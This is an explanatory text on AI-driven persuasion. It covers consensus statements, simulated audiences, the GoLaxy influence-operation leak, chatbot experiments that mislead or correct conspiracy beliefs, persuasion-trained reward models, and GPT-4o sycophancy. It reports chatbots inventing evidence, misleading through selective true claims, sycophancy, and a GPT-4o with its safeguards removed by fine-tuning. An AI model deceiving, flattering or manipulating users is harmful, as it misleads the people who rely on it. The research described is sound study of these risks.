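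Ranked voting takes no account of how strongly people feel. If Ana's endorsement of statement 2 were only 71 and Ben's only 66, statement 2 would still beat statement 1 by two votes to one, even though its scores would total 157 against statement 1's 195. But nobody gains influence by exaggerating a score, and the method doesn't require Ana's 70 to mean the same as Carl's. Comparing statements two at a time also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. If each person voted only for a favourite, a close copy of statement 2 could divide Ana's and Ben's votes and leave a three-way tie with statement 1. In two-way comparisons, both versions still beat statement 1.

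Statement 3 cannot win such an election while statement 1 is a candidate, because all three people prefer statement 1. The sponsor would have to interfere earlier, for instance by instructing the generator to recommend a car park in every draft. The vote would then be fair, but the result would still suit the sponsor. People could detect this interference from the generator's published instructions, but not from the voting rule alone.

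### Simulated respondents

The personalized reward model predicts only how a person would rank statements. Researchers also build simulated respondents that can answer new questions or take part in a conversation. The simplest method is to give a language model a description of a person and ask it to reply as that person would. The description can come from someone's survey answers or from an interview transcript, which can include reasons and experiences that a survey didn't ask about. It can also describe a type of person instead of an individual.

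In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues built such types from a Dutch survey on climate policy with more than 12,000 respondents. The survey recorded people's backgrounds, their attitudes and the arguments they gave in their own words. A language model first sorted the written arguments by topic. K-means clustering, a standard statistical method, then grouped similar respondents. For each group, the language model wrote a profile of an imaginary person, or persona, with attitudes, motives, typical arguments and a few representative quotations. Each persona represents the middle of its group. The method also puts people with unusual combinations of views into these groups, and they may not recognise themselves in any of the profiles.

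Xia and colleagues used the personas to add missing voices to a discussion. Their system compares a group's conversation with the list of personas, chooses one whose perspective nobody has raised, and looks for points that such a person would dispute. It then searches a collection of documents for evidence and presents the counterargument to the group. In an experiment on home insulation rules and offshore wind power, when the system presented counterarguments, fewer participants moved further in the direction their group already leaned. An AI facilitator that looked for common ground seemed to have the opposite effect. The result is tentative because only 16 students took part, but it lends some support to Sætra's doubts about agreement as a goal.

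In research, simulated respondents also let developers test a system before recruiting real people. Jiang and colleagues, for example, first tested Co-STORM with a language model playing the user. Simulated respondents can also judge far more texts than human raters could. A developer can train a persuasive model against a simulated audience, so the simulation's accuracy matters outside research too.

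AI predicts individual people's reactions with limited accuracy. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people in the United States each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions and then rated an AI summary of other people's opinions. The researchers gave language models the same opinions and summaries and asked them to predict the ratings. The correlations between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 means the patterns of ratings agree perfectly and 0 means they don't agree at all, never exceeded 0.4. The models did best at predicting whether people would feel represented by a summary and whether they would consider it suitable for making policy, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35.

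A small model trained on 3,600 of the human judgements reached an average correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in that comparison. The trained model was also much faster, taking 0.03 seconds per judgement while most of the others took more than eight. With the Habermas Machine, too, a small model trained on people's actual rankings was part of a system that beat a much larger one. Still, a correlation of 0.48 leaves more than three quarters of the variation between people's ratings unexplained. Some of that is probably noise that no model could predict, since the same person might give a summary a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow.

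Predictions about averages can be more accurate than predictions about individuals, because many individual errors cancel out. When the trained model ranked five AI systems by the overall score of their summaries, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.70. The correlation was 0.90 for neutrality alone and 0.60 for how well the summaries represented people's opinions. These figures are rough because there were only five systems, but they suggest that a simulated audience may be good enough to choose between two versions of a text for a large public, even if it is poor at predicting what one reader will think.

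Errors do not cancel out if simulated people all miss the same things. *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026) reports 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five language-model agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. On a standard measure of discussion quality, the agents scored 2.94 and human groups 2.98, a difference that could be due to chance. But the agents expressed a much narrower range of perspectives, with a diversity score of 6.5 against 18.8 for people. The agents' views also spread further apart as they talked, while people's views drew closer together.

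A developer who tests a statement on a simulated group may never hear an objection that an unusual participant would have raised, and could also get a wrong idea of whether discussion will bring people together. Someone who reads only the transcripts could easily take the simulated discussions for a good substitute, because they are as courteous and well argued as the real ones. Instructing the agents to follow the norms of good deliberation slightly improved shared understanding, but the improvement did not hold up once the researchers corrected for differences between topics.

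Most of these tests measure whether a model can predict what people will say about a text. A system that aims to persuade needs to predict how much the text will change their beliefs. The PUPPET study tested language models on this second prediction. Someone may endorse a statement that doesn't change what they believe, or dislike one that still makes them less sure.

### Audience profiles for influence: the GoLaxy documents

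GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, has built profiles of people who did not volunteer, unlike the participants in these experiments, who knew that researchers were collecting their opinions. A research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, which he examined with the political scientist Brett Benson. They have made the collection public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked it, and that most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

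GoLaxy's main product for this purpose is a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei. According to the analysis, GoPro follows political events and debate about them, identifies people worth targeting, generates text for particular audiences, and distributes it through hundreds of fake accounts. The first three functions correspond closely to a subject model, an audience model and a text generator.

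GoLaxy's profiles draw on social media and other records. During the debate about Hong Kong's national security law, the company claims to have identified about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders among 180,000 Twitter users. For Taiwan, it compiled detailed files on 170 politicians and obtained about 23 million household registration records. One project was to sort people mentioned in the news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective figures. In an essay for *The New York Times*, reprinted in *The Salt Lake Tribune* as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy fits its content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities.

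Political campaigns have long divided the public into types. Goldstein told The Record in *The GoLaxy papers* that a decade ago he grouped people by 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race and income, which was considered good enough. He was alarmed that GoLaxy might tailor a fake persona to a single target.

In another Taiwan project, GoLaxy planned to simulate its audiences by reproducing the preferences, ways of thinking and language styles of target groups. It also planned to create at least 100 virtual characters who could talk with people in Mandarin, Hoklo and English. It is unclear how far the project got. The Online Citizen describes it as a plan, but Taipei Times (2026) reports that GoLaxy had created the characters. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge in their essay that the documents contain no examples of conversations between personas and real users.

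The methods resemble those of the deliberation researchers, but the terms on which people take part are very different.

| | Habermas Machine | GoLaxy's system |
|---|---|---|
| Information about people | Opinions and critiques they wrote for the session | Social media posts, news reports and personal records |
| Objective | Statements that the group endorses | Wider support for the Chinese government's positions |
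| What people know about the source | An algorithm wrote the statements | Fake accounts pose as ordinary users |
| Chance to object | Critiques lead to a revised statement | None built in for the target |

GoLaxy denies most of this account. It told *The New York Times* that it had not created a bot network or tools for psychological profiling, that it had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections, and that its products mainly use open data. After the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website.

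The documents are stronger evidence of what GoLaxy collected and hoped to do than of what it achieved. Goldstein and Benson call AI-driven propaganda "operational" in their essay, and *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) repeats that the company uses its profiles to manipulate targets through adaptable AI personas. But New York Times reporters could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically. Former US officials told the reporters they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States, although the company held profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress.

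In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly for local governments and other public bodies at home. Many of its firms sell software that helps human commentators post when told to. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts researchers traced to GoLaxy were at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. She argues that generative AI could help these firms work abroad, because they have few staff who know foreign languages well. GoLaxy itself wrote in its documents that it was difficult to create large numbers of convincing accounts without the platforms noticing.

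There is even less evidence that the campaigns changed anyone's mind. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies, apparently to little effect, and public opposition later forced the government to abandon them. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese information operations, told *The New York Times* that such operations "are harder than they sound". In Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says it is unclear whether AI increases their impact. Experiments on AI persuasion have also found that tailoring messages to individuals makes them only slightly more persuasive. The profiles may therefore be more useful for deciding whom to approach, as in Hong Kong, than for working out what would persuade a particular person.

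## One chatbot instructed to correct or to mislead

If a system's objective determines how it uses information about a subject and an audience, a new instruction should be enough to turn a helpful chatbot into a misleading one. Costello and colleagues tested this in the experiments that included the conversation about chemtrails, adapting a method from earlier research in which the chatbot argued only against conspiracy theories.

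### The original debunking study

People who believe the same conspiracy theory often have different reasons for it, so a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced a particular person. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, tested whether a chatbot could respond to each person's own reasons. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. An AI model condensed each answer into a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds, and rated the statement again.

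Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello says the effect was four to five times larger than his team had expected, so they rechecked all the data. Participants were still nearly as sceptical two months later. These results surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional or social needs and that evidence would hardly affect them.

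The result has held up with other models. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue with Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. In an experiment with 1,224 people, the conversations substantially reduced belief in these theories, which should be especially hard to dislodge because they are centuries old and often tied to religious or political identity.

### Reversing the instruction

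For the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans across four studies. Each participant was asked to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and give reasons to believe it and reasons to doubt it. An AI model checked that the answer expressed uncertainty, and the analysis included only people whose confidence in the theory was between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for the theory, which they call "bunking", or against it. In every study except the third, its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence whichever side it argued. Each conversation ended after the participant sent ten messages, or earlier if they chose.

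The researchers wanted undecided participants because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. If a chatbot moved believers down by 10 points and sceptics up by 5, the gap might come from differences between the people rather than between the arguments. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and only 2 per cent as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading someone.

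The first study used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained further to remove almost all its safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third added an instruction to be truthful.

| | Safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o | Standard GPT-4o with truth constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | 13.6 points | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
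| Fall in belief when it argued against | 12.1 points | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| Conversations in which it tried to argue for, as instructed | 97% | 97% | 85% |
| Conversations in which it tried to argue against, as instructed | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| False claims when it argued for | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when it argued against | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The compliance rates for the truth-constrained study come from an earlier version of the paper. A separate AI model judged whether the chatbot had tried to persuade, and another AI system with web access rated the accuracy of the chatbot's claims. The researchers counted a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100.

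In the first two studies, the chatbot was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. The margins of error allow for a difference of up to about four points in either study, which is small compared with effects of 12 or 13 points. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o did almost nothing to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories, but they did seem to make its claims more accurate when it argued against them. Without the safeguards, more than a tenth of those claims were false, so some participants reached a better-founded belief partly because of invented evidence.

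A conversation contained about 12 or 13 checkable claims relevant to the participant's theory. For the standard model, that works out to roughly three false claims in each misleading conversation and one false claim in every two correcting conversations. Most of the misleading chatbot's claims were therefore not clearly false, even when it was free to lie.

### What participants thought of the chatbots

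Participants in the first study rated the misleading chatbot's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 and the correcting chatbot's at 3.84. They also thought the misleading one gave them more new information (6.15 out of 10 against 5.14) and found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased. The standard GPT-4o produced much the same pattern. One sentence in the paper about the pooled studies reports the opposite pattern, but it conflicts with these averages and with the paper's abstract and discussion.

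Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. In the first study, it rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the chatbot had misled, and by 0.37 among the others. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading chatbot had an easier task because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, while the correcting chatbot had to challenge their judgement. A developer who used these trust ratings to measure success would have rated the misleading chatbot higher.

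### Undoing the damage

After each misleading conversation, the researchers told the participant that the AI might have given them false information. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. With the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

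Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect of the misleading chatbot, since participants ended up believing the theory less than they had originally. But people who talked only to the correcting chatbot ended up 12 or 13 points below their starting level, so those who were misled first remained more inclined to believe the theory, by about 6 points in the first study and 10 in the second. The two corrections were different conversations, so the deception may not explain the whole gap.

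The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had just read, and came with an admission that the first chatbot had misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of this.

### Why these conversations change minds

Knowing why the correcting conversations work helps explain why the misleading ones did too. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people whose belief in a conspiracy theory averaged about 81 out of 100. They changed one feature of the original conversation at a time to see which change weakened the effect.

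| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, GPT-4** | |
| Original version | 10.9 points |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |
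| **Second experiment, GPT-5.2** | |
| Original version | 14.6 points |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 points |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 points |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In a conversation about 9/11, for instance, it might ask participants to think about the victims and first responders. Its specific factual claims fell from about 13 per conversation to fewer than one.

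Participants' explanations are consistent with this. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their particular reasons, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, but the effect was still close to 11 points among those with low trust.

The first experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half the original effect. Warmth, length or an appearance of neutrality may therefore have had effects too small to detect. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including citations and precise details, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

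It is encouraging that many conspiracy believers respond to evidence when someone supplies it. But a misleading chatbot can exploit this, because readers respond to whatever they take to be evidence, and a language model can invent a document or a statistic as fluently as it can report a real one. If the misleading chatbot succeeded by inventing evidence, it should do much worse when it has to stick to the truth.

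### The truth constraint

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence", whether it was arguing for the theory or against it. It still had to try to persuade half of the participants to believe theories that were almost all false.

The average rise in belief dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6. The correcting effect was 11.0 points, not reliably different from the effect in the earlier studies. The share of false claims in misleading conversations fell from 22.8 per cent to 5.9 per cent, so the model must have been able to identify many of the claims as false, and its earlier falsehoods were not simply mistakes.

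According to the earlier version of the paper, the chatbot did not try to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 such conversations and found that it often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate information. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, about as much as a deliberate correction.

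Refusals explain only part of the drop. Even in conversations where the chatbot promoted the theory, its effect was much smaller than in the first two studies. Among theories that the truth-constrained chatbot would argue both for and against, correcting had an advantage of about three points over promoting.

A few sentences in the system prompt produced all these effects, so the truth constraint is an unusually easy safeguard to add. But an operator who wants to mislead people can leave those sentences out. The researchers present the constraint as a proof of concept and do not expect it to stop a determined person.

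### Misleading people with accurate claims

Even under the truth constraint, people who talked to the misleading chatbot came to believe the theory a little more. The false claims that remained, about two in every three conversations, may explain part of this. Costello and colleagues think much of it was due to paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression.

The researchers had noticed signs of this in all three studies. According to the earlier version of the paper, the quarter of misleading conversations in which the chatbot's claims were most accurate still raised belief by 13.4 points in the first study, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The first figure is almost exactly the average for all misleading conversations in that study. The comparison is limited because the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and theories that a chatbot can support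 with accurate claims may be more plausible to begin with. Still, the chatbot could mislead people without telling them many falsehoods.

Suppose someone is unsure whether councillors closed Mill Street to cars in order to enrich a property developer. A chatbot could mislead them using only statements that a fact-checker would mark as true. It could say that the developer bought a building on the street two months before the vote, that she went to school with the leader of the council, and that the minutes of one meeting are missing. It could leave out that she bought eleven other buildings around the town that year, that the town has only one secondary school, and that a burst pipe destroyed all the council's papers from that month.

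The truth constraint applies only to statements, so the system can still send whichever permitted message moves the reader furthest towards the sponsor's target. An accuracy score, as in the scheme for choosing between messages, is based on the belief that the statements produce. It would penalise the three statements about the developer because they lead the reader to a false conclusion. It would also be much harder to apply, since someone would have to decide what a reader ought to conclude.

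Paltering is hard to catch for the same reason. Costello and colleagues point out that automated deception monitors may miss it, just as fact-checkers do, and that users may not realise they are being misled.

### Newer models

GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by the time the paper's latest version appeared in July 2026, so the fourth study tested four newer models on the remaining 1,272 participants. These models had their standard safeguards and were allowed to lie. Together, the studies gave no consistent evidence that correcting people was easier than misleading them, so the original result was not specific to GPT-4o.

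GPT-5.2 was the exception, because it almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Yet when Costello and colleagues used it in *Just the Facts* to argue against conspiracy theories that people firmly believed, it lowered belief by 14.6 points. Together, the two results suggest that a developer can release a model that is good at correcting people and will rarely mislead them in this way, even when an operator instructs it to.

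The protection this gives depends on who controls the model. The first study began with a version of GPT-4o that had lost its safeguards through further training, and anyone with the access and skill could do the same to other models. A refusal also depends on the model recognising the request as harmful. Well-known conspiracy theories are fairly easy to recognise, and the study did not test whether GPT-5.2 would refuse to give a slanted account of a tax proposal or a street closure.

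### How far the symmetry goes

On average, misleading conversations changed beliefs as much as correcting ones did, but similar averages can hide different patterns. In the first study, 16 per cent of participants in correcting conversations moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent in misleading ones. Misleading more often produced small changes. It persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while correcting persuaded a smaller number to mostly abandon the theory.

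Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes of mind, though they say this needs more research. The scale may account for some of the difference, because participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by that much.

The gap was much clearer in the mock social media posts that the researchers asked participants to write. Correcting conversations had a large positive effect on these posts, while misleading ones had little effect, even though both had changed what people said they believed. People may be cautious about endorsing a claim that they have only just started to find plausible. If real posts follow the same pattern, a misleading chatbot would do less harm beyond its own users than the changes in private belief suggest.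 But nobody published the posts, and a belief can affect how someone votes or whether they get vaccinated without appearing online.

Undecided participants were the right choice for a fair comparison, but truth may have the least advantage with them. Someone unsure about a claim probably has little knowledge to test a chatbot's evidence against. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They asked people questions about physics, probability and logic that had definite answers, then had a chatbot argue for the right answer or a wrong one.

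In their first experiment, 123 students each had five such conversations with GPT-4.5. The last was about a question on which the student had been especially unsure, and the chatbot always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded students 82 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 76 per cent when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first conversation, about a question the student had answered confidently, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, although with so few students this difference could also be due to chance. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage in arguing for the truth only among people who were already very confident in their answer.

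Conspiracy theories may work differently from physics questions. *Just the Facts* shows that a chatbot can move firm believers in conspiracy theories towards the truth, but nobody has run the opposite experiment, which would try to persuade people who are almost certain that the moon landings were real that they were faked. If those people barely changed their minds, chatbots would be equally able to correct and to mislead only with undecided people. That would still matter, since undecided people are the ones a campaign would most want to reach.

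In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned to ignore a chatbot that kept misleading them only if someone told them the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed a consistently accurate chatbot 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without it, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent. People never get such clear feedback on many of the subjects they ask chatbots about, such as history or politics.

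It is also unknown how long the misleading effect would last. Researchers could follow people for two months after correcting their beliefs, but it would be unethical to leave people misinformed for that long. Every participant the chatbot misled received a correction straight away, so the two effects can be compared only in the minutes after a conversation.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object more broadly to judging these conversations by ratings taken just before and after. They studied the published transcripts of the 2024 experiments and found that the participants most invested in a theory often resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as they would a naive person, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A standard survey doesn't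 record what people think the chatbot is or whose interests they suspect it serves, though either could determine whether they listen to its evidence. Wardle and colleagues also warn that arguing with resistant people may strengthen their beliefs, and that an average fall in belief across all participants would hide this.

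## What happens when a model is trained for persuasion, approval or accuracy

The chatbots in the conspiracy experiments changed sides because of a few sentences in their instructions. Training can instead build an objective into the model itself. Because training reinforces behaviour that scores well, a model can also acquire a tendency that nobody asked for.

### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of response that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score for ChatGPT's models combines several *reward signals*, each with its own weight. These signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

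Rejection fine-tuning and best-of-*k* selection are simpler methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes several drafts, a judge picks the best, and the developer trains the model to imitate only that draft. In best-of-*k* selection, a reward model picks one of *k* drafts to send, and the network stays unchanged.

Best-of-*k* selection achieves more when the drafts differ more. Suppose the persuasive effects of a model's drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model predicts them perfectly. The best of 12 drafts will be about 1.6 points more persuasive than an average draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points. If the drafts differ half as much, both gains are halved. The gains are also smaller if the reward model makes mistakes.

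### Training for persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of these methods. Between December 2024 and May 2025, adults in the United Kingdom discussed politics with 19 language models. The three studies included 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

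To build a reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, along with each person's opinion before and after. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict whether it would persuade the person. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one this model rated most likely to persuade. The researchers also trained chatbots without a reward model, by having them imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

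They tested both methods on two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Without training for persuasion, these models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average. The reward model added 2.3 points. Imitation added 0.3, which could be due to chance. The smaller Llama, which can run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without getting past the safeguards on a leading company's model.

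The reward model helped much less with commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, adding 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so the reward model has less to choose between. They also think their method understates what a reward model can do, because it only compared replies written under the same persuasion strategy.

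The researchers put the gain from post-training at up to 51 per cent and the gain from prompting at up to 27 per cent. For the two Llama models together, the reward model's gain of 2.3 points is an increase of about 32 per cent.

Some of the largest differences came from training the researchers didn't do. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI says its major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT focused on personality and helpfulness, so the model may have become more persuasive as a side effect.

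Tailoring the conversation to the individual had little effect. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, education, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

The 27 per cent gain from prompting came from an instruction to present facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to use information moved them by 10.6. Telling the chatbot to use moral appeals or deep canvassing worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. The result agrees with the finding that chatbots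 lost most of their effect on conspiracy beliefs when they had to argue without evidence.

The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and 75 per cent among the commercial models. The researchers assigned strategies at random but not the number of claims, and a strategy that adds claims may also change other things about a conversation, so the claims themselves may not have caused the extra persuasion. Still, the reward model, which was trained only on changes in opinion, also scored replies with more claims higher.

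Many of the extra claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent did. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

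| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to Llama | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling the larger Llama to use invented information | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −2.5 points |

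The last row suggests that false claims weren't what persuaded people, because a chatbot with permission to invent them did no better. The number of inaccurate claims also had no clear link with persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. They cautiously conclude that the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product. A model that has to produce one fact after another may run out of reliable ones.

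This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which a truth constraint removed more than half of the misleading chatbot's effect. The difference is probably due to the topics. Almost all the conspiracy theories were false, so there was little accurate evidence for them, while a chatbot arguing for or against a tax can usually find true facts to support its position. The test with invented information was also weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

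Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personal data would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed with it at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or about seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

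In the first study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's influence on opinions remained a month later. However, the researchers doubt that many people outside a paid survey would sit through a long political discussion full of facts.

### Training for approval

Few companies train a general chatbot to win political arguments, but they all want users to like their chatbots. A model that agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophantic*. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

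The update combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

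An invented example shows how rewarding approval can lead a model to go along with a user's mistake. One draft corrects the mistake and scores 9 for correctness and 5 for approval, while another goes along with it and scores 6 and 9. If correctness has 80 per cent of the weight, the correction wins by 8.2 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the agreeable draft wins by 7.5 to 7.0, even though nobody has told the model to agree with mistakes.

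OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The standard test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

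The trial failed as a safeguard because it used much the same measure as the training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over such problems even if user trials look good.

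This is the company's own early assessment, and because several changes went out together, it can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Other evidence also points to ratings as a cause. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines tests for sycophancy, cites work by Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy to training signals that reward agreeable answers over correct ones. But Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began, so ratings are not the only source.

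### Flattery in newer models

Sycophancy is hard to reduce to one number, because a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes a test in which models changed their answer 46 per cent of the time when the user only asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Other tests vary how strongly and when the user objects, or measure how far a model goes to protect a user's self-image. Results can change substantially if the user phrases an opinion as a question instead of an assertion.

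*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured sycophancy through the arguments a chatbot mentions. The study used 30 decisions from economics experiments. In one, a person has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubles on the way but may get lost. The user tells the chatbot which way they are leaning, and the researchers count the considerations in its reply for and against that choice.

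Researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including models current in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but models have not become more sycophantic by this measure since 2024. The trend is reassuring, but counting arguments would miss some of the behaviour OpenAI described, such as fuelling a user's anger.

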